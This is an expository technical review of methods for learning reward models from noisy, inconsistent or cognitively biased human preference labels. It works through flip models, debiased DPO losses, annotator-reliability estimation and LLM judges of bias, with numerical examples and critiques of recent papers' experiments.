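Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward slightly with β fixed and adjusting β with the reward fixed. Each step is easy because the loss has a single minimum when one of the two is fixed, but it can have several when both vary. The researchers prove that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, provided the algorithm starts close enough to them. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so this confirms the mathematics but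 does not show that real annotators fit the model.

The weakest assumption is that everyone shares one reward function and differs only in how reliably they follow it. Suppose most annotators prefer detailed replies, but older annotators prefer short ones just as strongly. The model cannot represent a difference in taste, so it fits the disagreement by assigning older annotators a negative β, which reverses the meaning of their votes. In the example with two hypotheses, at β = −1, an older annotator's vote for the short reply would count as evidence of 7.4 to 1 that the detailed one is better.

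Requiring β to be at least zero would prevent the reversal, but those annotators' choices would then have no effect on the learned reward. Fitting a separate reward function for each group would preserve their preferences but leave less data for each function. The developer would also have to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow, because estimating β can't determine that.

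## Estimating which answers are wrong

A rationality coefficient describes an annotator or a kind of feedback, so it cannot pick out the one label in a careful annotator's work that is the wrong way round. The annotator may have hit the wrong button, or read a scale from 1 to 5 as if 1 were best. A flip model covers such mistakes by splitting the answer into two stages. The annotator first makes a noisily rational choice between replies A and B, and the dataset then records the opposite with probability ε, the flip rate:

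P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of choosing A under the choice formula. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for careless raters by treating 10% of answers as random. This is a flip model with ε = 0.05, because half of the random answers would match the rater's real choice.

### The probability that a label is a flip

Let d be the reward model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the other reply, with β = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

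odds of a flip = [ε / (1 − ε)] × exp(−d)

| Lead of the recorded winner (d) | Probability of a flip when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.45 |
| −4 | 0.86 |

When the reply labeled as preferred scores 2 lower than the other, a flip is slightly less likely than not. The annotator may really have chosen the lower-scoring reply, which happens 12% of the time under the choice formula. When the gap is 4, this happens only 2% of the time, so a flip becomes the better explanation.

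The calculation needs a value for ε, and one pair of replies cannot supply it. Suppose 80% of labels favour A over B. A difference in value of 1.39 and no flips would produce that share. So would a difference of 1.95 with a flip rate of 0.1, or a unanimous preference for A with a flip rate of 0.2. But if 80% of labels also favour B over C, the three explanations predict different results for A against C:

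| Flip rate | Difference in value, A over B and B over C | Predicted share of labels for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 88% |
| 0.2 | unlimited | 80% |

A developer can estimate a single flip rate from pairs in which one option is much better than the other, because noisily rational annotators would almost never get these wrong. This does not work if every pair can have its own flip rate, because a suitable rate could then explain almost any result for a given pair.

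### Alternating between labels and scores

The flip probabilities depend on the scores, and the scores depend on which labels the developer trusts. The usual solution is to alternate between the two:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels as recorded.
2. Use its scores to calculate each label's flip probability, q.
3. Refit the reward model, counting each label as 1 − q of a vote for the recorded winner and q of a vote for the other reply.
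4. Set ε to the average of q and return to step 2.

This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables. No round makes the recorded labels less probable under the model, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

An early mistake can then reinforce itself. Suppose 90% of the labels on medical questions favour the better reply, but the first reward model learned mostly from other topics and scores the worse reply higher by 4. If ε stays fixed at 0.1, the labels correct this error. The worse reply's lead falls to 1.9 after one round and to about zero after two, and the better reply leads by 1.5 after three.

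Now suppose the procedure can learn a separate flip rate for medical questions. In the first round, most of the medical labels contradict the scores by 4, so they look like flips, and the estimated rate jumps to 0.77. From then on, the procedure treats those labels, which are correct, as support for the worse reply. The estimated rate rises to 0.90 and then 0.93, while the worse reply's lead recovers from 1.9 to 2.6 and then 3.0.

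Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reduced this risk with a warm-up. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so they fitted the flip model during the early stage of training and only then began to alternate. On a dialogue dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the trained model ranked 97% to 99% of clean test pairs correctly with the warm-up, compared with 77% to 85% without it. Their proof that the flip model converges quickly assumes that the scores are already correct, so it does not apply when training starts from bad scores.

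Another safeguard is to start with some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used EM to combine two language models' labels for code comments and set the starting values from 400 human labels.

### A flip rate and a low β

Lowering β or raising the flip rate ε weakens the evidence from a label, but only raising ε can reverse it. In the earlier example, A is either better than B by 2 or worse by 2, and a label favours A. With β = 1 and no flips, the label multiplies the odds that A is better by 7.4. A flip rate of 0.1 reduces this factor to 4.1, and a rate of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged. At 0.9, the label divides the odds by 4.1, so it is evidence for B. Lowering β to zero only reduces the factor to 1. A β of −1 would reverse the label, but that is equivalent to keeping β = 1 and flipping every label.

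The two models also differ when one reply is much better than the other. If A is better or worse by 50, a label from an annotator with β = 0.1 still multiplies the odds by 148, since even a very noisy annotator should notice so large a difference. With a flip rate of 0.1, no label can multiply the odds by more than 9, because accidental flips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs.

Reversing an annotator's labels makes sense if the annotator misunderstood the scale, but in the medical example it turned good labels into bad ones. A developer who is unsure which case applies can require ε to stay below 0.5. This gives up the chance to recover reversed labels but avoids reversing good ones.

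### One flip rate for every label

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same, known flip rate. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from it and correct the loss instead of the labels. Let L be the usual loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The debiased loss is

[(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

The debiased loss, averaged over possible flips, equals the usual loss on the label before any flip. For example, suppose the flip probability ε is 0.1 and the annotator's real choice leads by 2 in the current scores. The usual loss is 0.127 for the real choice and 2.127 for the reverse. The debiased loss is −0.123 if the recorded label matches the real choice and 2.377 if it was flipped. The average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, the usual loss for the real choice.

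At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. No other formula could do better, because each label is then equally likely to favour either reply, whatever the annotator preferred. The correction needs more labels as ε approaches 0.5. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the number must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

They tested the loss mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons instead of fitting a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more probable it has become than under the earlier model. In one experiment, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the debiased version reached 0.99, as high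 as training on clean labels. The researchers had set the flip rate themselves, so the method used its exact value.

A more direct approach is to choose the scores that make the recorded labels most probable under the flip model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss equivalent to this. The next table shows how strongly one label pulls the two scores apart under each method when ε = 0.1.

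| Current lead of the recorded winner | Ordinary loss | Debiased loss | Flip-model likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The debiased loss has a larger gradient than the ordinary one on every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct majority to outweigh the flips. But most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, and a large network can fit many of them individually, in which case nothing outweighs a flip. The gradient with respect to the score difference also never drops below 0.125 in magnitude, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The likelihood nearly ignores labels that the scores strongly contradict, which limits the damage from flips when the scores are right but also makes wrong scores harder to correct.

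Nobody knows the real flip rate, so a developer may guess it badly. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still finds the right solution if the assumed rate is too high. But the proof assumes that, without flips, annotators would always pick the same reply, which noisily rational annotators don't do. If 80% of them prefer A and there are no flips, assuming a rate of 0.1 inflates the difference in scores from 1.39 to 1.95, and assuming 0.2 makes it grow without limit. A still ranks first, but at an assumed rate of 0.2 the estimated share of annotators who prefer it approaches 100%.

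To test the methods, Wang and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a set of human comparisons of summaries and trained reward models on the result. Each reward model picked the best of 20 summaries from a language model with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default summary. The figures show how often the pick won.

| Labels flipped by the researchers | Ordinary loss | Debiased loss | Flip-model likelihood |
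|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.4% | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| 40% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 77.5% |

The likelihood's advantage was smaller on dialogues. With 40% of answers flipped, the likelihood won 72.6% of comparisons and the debiased loss won 72.4%. Across both datasets and all flip levels, the likelihood beat the debiased loss by about 4 points for each of the two language models tested.

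### A correction term for each label

An earlier method gives up the single rate and lets individual labels be exceptions. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a term δ to the difference in scores for each label:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + δ)))

A large δ makes a label probable even when the scores contradict it, so the reward model doesn't have to change its scores to fit that label. To avoid fitting every label this way, R3M adds a penalty of λ × |δ|. The best δ at each step is log(1/λ − 1) − d, or zero if that is negative. Here d is the score difference in favor of the label. With λ = 0.5, a label that the scores contradict by 4 gets δ = 4, and its pull on the scores falls from 0.98 to 0.5, because no label's pull can exceed λ.

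R3M assumes that wrong labels are rare. Its guarantee requires their number to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover a dataset where a constant 10% of labels are wrong. The proof also sets the penalty at the equivalent of λ = 1, where the formula leaves every δ at zero and R3M is the same as ordinary fitting. The proof therefore shows that ordinary fitting can tolerate a few outliers, but gives no reason to prefer R3M. In experiments on simulated robot tasks with three kinds of error, however, R3M beat ordinary fitting in 26 of 27 settings.

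In Anthropic's dataset of human judgments of chatbot dialogues, R3M treated 1.2% of the labels as outliers, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% are noisy. The correct labels are unknown, so the estimate depends heavily on how a method distinguishes wrong labels from close calls.

### Flip rates that depend on the example

Annotators probably make more mistakes when comparing two long, technical replies than two short ones. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate a flip rate for each pair from the replies' lengths, how predictable they are to a language model, and how far apart their current scores are. They then fit the flip-model likelihood with DPO, alternating between updating the flip rates and updating the language model.

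Their main experiments used a language model with a billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH Golden, with up to 40% of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, the models ranked this share of clean test pairs correctly:

| Labels flipped by the researchers | Ordinary DPO | Debiased loss | Flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
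| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of the preference labels in HH Golden flipped, the method ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.0% for the best competing method. With a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 78.9% on UltraFeedback at the same flip rate, compared with 66.6% for the best competing method.

Accuracy hardly falls as flips increase from 20% to 40%, a suspiciously good result that owes much to how the researchers made the flips. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from its features and reversed the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8. The flips were therefore concentrated in recognisable kinds of pair. A flip model that used only the lengths of the replies predicted the true probabilities with a correlation of 0.94, and reversing the labels of the pairs it rated likely to be flipped restored most of the data. Real mistakes are probably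 harder to predict. On UltraFeedback without added flips, replies from the new method beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

The features are also the same whichever reply the annotator chose, so the flip model cannot represent a habit of favouring the longer reply, though it can learn that annotators err more often when one reply is much longer.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out that flip rates that vary between examples are generally not identifiable from noisy labels alone. They add a small set of trusted labels, which a developer might get from experts or by asking several people the same question. The method applies to ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs-up, and gives each reply two flip rates. μ is the probability that the reply gets a thumbs-down if it is good, and ν is the probability that it gets a thumbs-up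 if it is bad.

If the rates are known, undoing the flips is simple for a group of similar replies:

true share of good replies = (share of thumbs-up − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a group with 52% thumbs-up contains 60% good replies. CleanRM estimates these flip rates by adjusting them until the corrected ratings match the trusted ones on replies with similar content. It then trains the reward model with a version of the debiased loss that uses both rates.

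Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped others at rates that varied from reply to reply. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model predicts those labels less accurately than always predicting their average would.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
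| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Replacing the individual rates with a single one cut R² on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10, although this test favours individual rates because the researchers used them to generate the noise. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 when the researchers set the flip rate at 20% and used only a fifth of the reserved clean labels. CleanRM had a higher average absolute error on HelpSteer than one rival method (0.163 versus 0.076).

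The "clean" labels in these experiments were the datasets' original ratings, converted to yes or no. They were clean only in that the researchers had not flipped them. A developer with real data has to find enough labels that are actually more trustworthy than the rest. If 10% of the labels of one kind are flipped, an estimate of that rate from 100 checked labels has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and a dataset may contain many kinds of label.

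### Learning whom to trust from disagreement

When several people judge the same pairs, their disagreements show how reliable each person is, even without an answer key. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate observers' error rates this way with the EM algorithm, and most later methods build on theirs.

Suppose three annotators err independently and are each right more often than not. The first two agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If two annotators have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability

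[1 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1)] / 2

The agreement rates between the three pairs of annotators give three equations for the annotators' accuracies, and the only solution with all three above chance is 90%, 80% and 60%. Their votes therefore multiply the odds in favour of the answer they pick by 9, 4 and 1.5 respectively. If the first annotator picks A and the other two pick B, the odds are 9 to 6 in favour of A, so the minority answer is probably right.

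*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) applies this to chatbots with a method called RGPO. Each comparison has an unknown true answer, which may be A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer, so the method can represent an annotator who avoids committing by calling everything a tie. EM alternates between estimating the true answers and updating the tables. RGPO then drops the estimated ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

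The extra weight is small. If five equally reliable annotators split 3 to 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.51, and a unanimous pair gets 0.88. Estimating the true answers matters more, raising the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators) and from 12% to 32% in 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2.

Huang and colleagues added no artificial flips, so their gains are smaller and more believable than those from simulations. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) trained on MultiPref, RGPO had a win rate of 38.3% against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for answer length, compared with 35.6% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, RGPO's win rate was 46.6% and DPO's was 43.7%. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, RGPO did 1.1 points better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 points worse on Arena-Hard.

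Some of the benefit could come simply from dropping doubtful pairs. To check this, the researchers instead removed the pairs that annotators had said they were least confident about. That brought the AlpacaEval 2 figure to 36.1%, below RGPO's 38.3%, though the two methods did not drop the same number of pairs.

Reliability scores for individual annotators may be inaccurate. The lowest ones in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs, a problem that partial pooling addresses. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all annotators in the same position on the list of answers as one person. RGPO also assumes that each comparison has a true answer that all the annotators are trying to report, an assumption that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds throughout RLHF.

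### Errors that annotators share

Reliability estimates of this kind assume that annotators err independently given the true answer, and shared habits break that assumption. *CARE* (2026), which studies language models as judges, gives wordiness and formality as examples of features that can sway a whole panel.

Suppose that in 20% of pairs the longer reply is worse, but its length makes it look better to everyone. Each annotator picks the better-looking reply 90% of the time, independently of the others. Any two annotators then agree on 82% of all pairs, the same rate as if each were independently correct 90% of the time. The method will therefore estimate each annotator's accuracy at 90%, although it is only 74%. On the affected pairs, a majority of five picks the worse reply 99% of the time.

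Adding annotators who share a bias toward longer replies cannot help, because they would give the same labels if the longer replies really were better. *JABER* considers both explanations, that the annotators are biased and that the longer replies are better, and updates the probability of each as new judgments come in. Those judgments have to come from someone who may not share the bias, or they will fit both explanations equally well.

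The method underestimates the accuracy of an annotator who resists the bias. Suppose one person finds the better reply 95% of the time on every kind of pair. That person disagrees with the others on most of the affected pairs, so the method estimates their accuracy at 77%. It then gives the best annotator's vote a factor of 3.3 and everyone else's a factor of 9.

Replacing people with language models does not make the errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that errors in a panel of language models were so strongly correlated that the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes, and its best member did better alone than the majority. Shared errors also weaken comparisons between a model and human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that any test that treats annotators' labels as correct will also score a language model as correct when it repeats their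 errors.

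## Discounting answers that look biased

When annotators share a bias, their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy, so the bias has to be detected another way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth, 2026) uses a language model to do this. Given the question, the possible answers and the annotator's choice, the model estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A high D lowers the rationality parameter β for that comparison, so the comparison has little effect on the reward model.

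### From a bias score to β

The formula is

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. θ is the value of D at which β equals 0.5, and k sets how steeply β falls around that point.

The standard example is the Linda problem from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In the study, 142 students read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then chose whether it was more probable that (A) she is a bank teller or (B) she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. B cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 121 students chose it. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

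Suppose k is 10, θ is 0.4, and the judge gives D = 0.9 to a choice of B and D = 0.1 to a choice of A. Then β is logistic(−5) = 0.007 for an annotator who picks B, and logistic(3) = 0.95 for one who picks A. If three annotators pick B and one picks A, training with β = 1 for everyone puts B ahead by 1.1, while training with the adjusted values puts A ahead by 4.8.

In this example, one vote for A outweighs up to 142 votes for B. But a vote for B never counts as a vote for A, as it would with a flip rate above 0.5, so the correction fails if nobody picks A.

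β no longer describes how a person chooses. If A is better by 2, the formula gives a probability of 87% to a choice of A and 50% to a choice of B, which add up to 137%. This happens because β depends on the answer the annotator has already given. It is really a weight on the comparison, and it favours A even if the annotators are tossing coins.

In their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues set k at 30 and θ at 0.40, so β drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as D rises from 0.33 to 0.47. This is close to deleting every comparison with a score above the threshold.

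### Scoring the answer or the question

The wrong answer to the Linda problem, B, tempts everyone who reads it, but only some people choose it. If D measured how misleading the question is, votes for A and B would get the same low β, and the majority for B would still win. Scoring the chosen answer instead doesn't discount the votes for A, which are the most useful ones here.

People can also give biased answers to ordinary questions. Horter and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees a patient with chest pain and heart failure but discusses only the asthma noted on the chart. Nothing about the case makes a mistake likely, but the answer suggests the doctor anchored on the earlier diagnosis.

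Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) earlier proposed tying reliability to the difficulty of the judgment. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, they adjust the choice formula for how well an annotator's feedback should match their real preferences, given what the annotator knows and can judge. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment relies on signals such as clicks, time spent or a model's prediction of difficulty. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than existing methods did.

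The idea that some items are harder to label than others is even older. *OpinionRank* (2021) describes a model called GLAD, in which the log-odds of a correct label depend on the annotator's skill and the item's difficulty. As an item gets harder, a skilled annotator's log-odds fall towards zero, or 50% accuracy, but never become negative. So difficulty can explain why annotators guess, but not why 85% of them agree on the wrong answer to the Linda problem.

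Horter and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on their smaller dataset. A model trained with β based on a score for the chosen answer was correct 54.6% of the time. When β was based on a score for the question alone, the model was correct 9.4% of the time, about the same as with no adjustment (9.9%). Using both scores gave 50.2%, and the researchers concluded that adding the question score made the results worse. But the test had only 21 questions, so the gap between 50.2% and 54.6% amounts to less than one question.

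The drop to 9.4% is too large to be chance, but the design made it almost inevitable. Biased labels outnumbered correct ones on every question, so no weight shared by all the labels on a question could rank the correct answer first. Real datasets also contain easy questions that most annotators get right. If people rely on length only when a comparison is hard, giving hard comparisons less weight would reduce the influence of length on the reward model. Difficulty scores can help in this way, but this experiment could not have detected it.

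### The experiments

Both datasets were originally tests of language models' own biases. The smaller one, BRU, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has 205 multiple-choice questions, written with a psychologist, on eight errors, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Fifteen of the questions test the conjunction fallacy.

The larger dataset, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), has 30,000 tests of 30 biases, set in 200 management situations. Each test has two versions, and the difference between the answers measures the bias. For example, a marketing manager has to decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. A higher chosen share in that version is evidence of anchoring.

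Horter and colleagues needed one correct answer to each question, although no share of the budget is wrong in itself. They treated the least biased option under Malberg and colleagues' measure as correct and the most biased option as the error. They left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias. They also got permission to train on the data, because its creators had asked people to use it only for evaluation.

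The researchers created the preference labels themselves, without human annotators. For each question, they labeled the biased answer as preferred in three comparisons and the correct answer as preferred in one. They fitted a reward model to these labels and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model Mistral 7B to choose between the two answers.

On 2,900 test questions from the larger dataset, where random guessing would score 50%, the model trained with adjusted β was correct 67.6% of the time. The same model without any of this training scored 42.4%, and models trained with a fixed β scored under 2%.

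The researchers also varied the number of biased labels:

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Random number for each question | 49.3% | 83.7% |

A second language model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the adjusted β. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by only half a point after the training.

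The results on BRU are much weaker. The adjusted model scored 49.2%, far above the 9% to 10% from fixed-β training but no better than a coin toss. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, which could be chance because that is fewer than two of the 21 test questions. The same trained model then answered 44.3% of 100 anchoring questions from the larger dataset correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. Horter and colleagues see this as evidence that what the model learned generalizes to new material, though both scores are below 50%.

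### Why every fixed β failed

The researchers tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and all led to the same collapse. A constant β only changes the scale of the scores, so with three biased labels for each correct one, the biased answer always scores highest. In the best fit, it leads by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1.

The larger scores also made little difference in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The method used, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question and divides by their spread, which largely removes the scale. A random β for each question failed for a related reason, because it gave all the labels on that question the same weight.

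A fixed β is therefore a weak baseline. It could not have corrected a biased majority however good the judge was, so the gap between 67.6% and 2% is little evidence of how good the method is. The untrained model's 42.4% is a more demanding comparison. The most informative comparison would be with a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, but Horter and colleagues did not report one.

### Where the correct answers come from

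The first row of the table shows why that test matters. With one label for each answer, the labels contain no information about which answer is correct, and the model trained on them with β = 1 scored 47.9%. The adjusted model scored 82.7%. On a separate set of questions, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. The match between these two figures could be partly a coincidence, but in this condition the information about which answer was correct can only have come from the judge.

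Adding simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer then lowered the score, to 67.6% and 53.5%, probably because the majority decides the questions on which the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge gives D = 0.49 to the correct answer and 0.51 to the biased one. With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, a correct label gets 1.8 times the β of a biased one. The correct answer wins if each answer has one label, but loses if there are three biased labels for each correct one.

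Improvement over fixed-β training also tended to be larger for the biases on which the judge was more accurate. Across the 29 types, the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both ranked the biases in the same order. All 21 types on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time improved by over 80 percentage points. The four on which it was right less than 55% of the time improved by at most one point.

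Fixed-β training had already reduced average accuracy to below 2%, so the poor judges could hardly have lowered it further. Horter and colleagues nonetheless find it reassuring that these judges did no further damage. The untrained model averaged 42.4%, so training probably made it much worse on those four biases.

#### Help from labelled examples

The judge for the larger dataset was a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, and on some biases it consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in all, to correct this by reversing the judge's scores where they ran the wrong way. If a judge is right 20% of the time, reversing its scores makes it right 80% of the time. The researchers also used labelled validation data to choose k and θ.

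According to the paper, the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias". This is hard to reconcile with the calibration procedure, which requires someone to know which bias each question tests and which answer shows it. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot replies don't include that information.

Twenty examples may also be too few to assess a mediocre judge. A judge that is right 60% of the time will get fewer than 10 of 20 right about 13% of the time. A rule that reverses any judge scoring below half would then reverse one that is right more often than not.

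The researchers tested how much error the method tolerates by adding random noise to the scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. On average, β still separated the two answers more widely when the judge was right than when it was wrong. But they only recalculated β and did not train new models. Random noise is also milder than a consistent misreading of one bias, which would skew the reward model on every question of that type.

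#### Recognising a bias and avoiding it

Language models have many of the same biases as people. Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases they tested for in at least some of the 20 models. They also chose not to check their dataset with a language model, because such judges are inconsistent and biased.

A judge can still be useful if recognising a bias is easier than avoiding it, and some evidence suggests it is. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 33.2% of the BRU questions correctly when it simply had to choose, and 79.0% when the prompt named the relevant bias and asked the model to look for it. Naming the bias is a large hint, but the newer GPT-4o could often name it without help. It identified the exact bias in 65% of the questions and a broader category or synonym in another 15%. Horter and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as the judge for these questions, and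 it picked out the biased answer in 98% of pairs.

Each of these questions contains one deliberate trap, so they are easier to diagnose than ordinary text. *BAIT* (2026) asked language models to find passages in news articles that could trigger readers' biases. Their average F1 score for detecting that a bias was present ranged from 0.89 for the illusory truth effect (believing a claim because it is repeated) to 0.34 for the bandwagon effect. Given ten examples, the models reported negativity bias in 39 articles on average, compared with 23 in the human-made answer key, and they reported hindsight bias too rarely. If a judge had the same tendencies, the method would discard many sound answers with a negative tone.

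Other biases cannot be detected from the chosen answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Because the pairs were identical, a judge that examined only the chosen stockings could not detect the bias. Randomising the order of the options handles this bias better than any score could.

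### What a test with human raters would need

A test with people needs correct answers that do not depend on either the raters or the judge. Logic gives such an answer for the Linda problem, but not for a choice between two tactful replies. Researchers could instead compare people's quick judgments with the judgments similar people make under better conditions.

Even answers to the Linda problem depend heavily on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave it to 361 students. Of those who worked alone with no reward for a correct answer, 58% chose B. This fell to 33% among those who worked alone but were offered $4 for the correct answer, and to 10% among those who were offered the money and could discuss the problem in groups of three. A researcher could train a reward model on judgments from unpaid people working alone,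 with and without the adjusted β, and see which version better predicts the judgments of people who were paid for correct answers and could discuss them.

The poorer conditions are easy to create for chatbot replies. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) collected unreliable comparisons from people working under time limits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' working conditions may systematically change which replies they reward. Randomly assigning raters to different conditions would test that claim and give the judge realistic errors to find.

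The test should also keep the mix of errors people produce. About 85% of answers were wrong in the original Linda experiment, but only about a third were wrong among the students whom Charness and colleagues paid. Ordinary training on the paid students' answers would already rank A first, so the adjustment would add little, and the judge's own mistakes could make the result worse.

Researchers would need to compare the method with training on the judge's verdicts alone, using the same questions. If both did equally well, the human answers would be adding nothing. Human answers are most likely to help where the judge can detect a bias but cannot predict what people want, as with the tactful replies. In those cases, it is also hardest to check whether D is right.

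Raters should also explain how they understood the question. Charness and colleagues quote the economist Colin Camerer's suggestion that some people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading, choosing B breaks no rule of probability. A judge that has learned the textbook answer would probably still give the choice a high D, and the method would then override an answer that was sound for the question as the rater understood it.

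## When bias cannot be told apart from preference

Before correcting a bias towards long replies, a developer has to know that it is a bias. In the earlier example, reply B was better than reply A by 0.5, but most raters picked A because its length affected them as much as an extra 1.0 of value. The developer sees only their choices, and at least four explanations fit them:

| Explanation | Value of A's extra length to raters | Bias towards length | A's real lead over B |
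|---|---|---|---|
| Raters want fuller replies | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half of the effect is a real preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Length only misleads raters | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Raters dislike length, but a strong bias hides it | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

In every row, the value and the bias add up to 1.0, and the choice formula depends only on that total. If the same split applies to all replies, the four explanations assign the same probability to every possible comparison. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, so more comparisons would not change their relative odds. Comparisons can identify the total effect of length, but not how much of it is preference and how much is bias.

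When preference cannot be separated from bias, it is unclear whether the chatbot should give reply A or reply B. Some other ambiguities in a reward model are harmless, such as a constant added to every score.

Changing the raters' working conditions helps separate bias from preference only if the developer makes a further assumption. Suppose the effect of length falls from 1.0 to 0.3 when raters have more time. Then 0.7 of the effect depends on haste, but to call that part a bias, the developer must assume that unhurried choices are closer to what people want. That assumption is plausible, but it does not follow from the choices.

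### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem goes far beyond length. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what people want from what they do. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A planner, which contains the person's skill, habits and biases, turns their reward function (what they want) into the policy. The learner observes the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

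For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, which is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. With such a planner, the raters who chose reply A might want anything, including the worst reply the chatbot could give.

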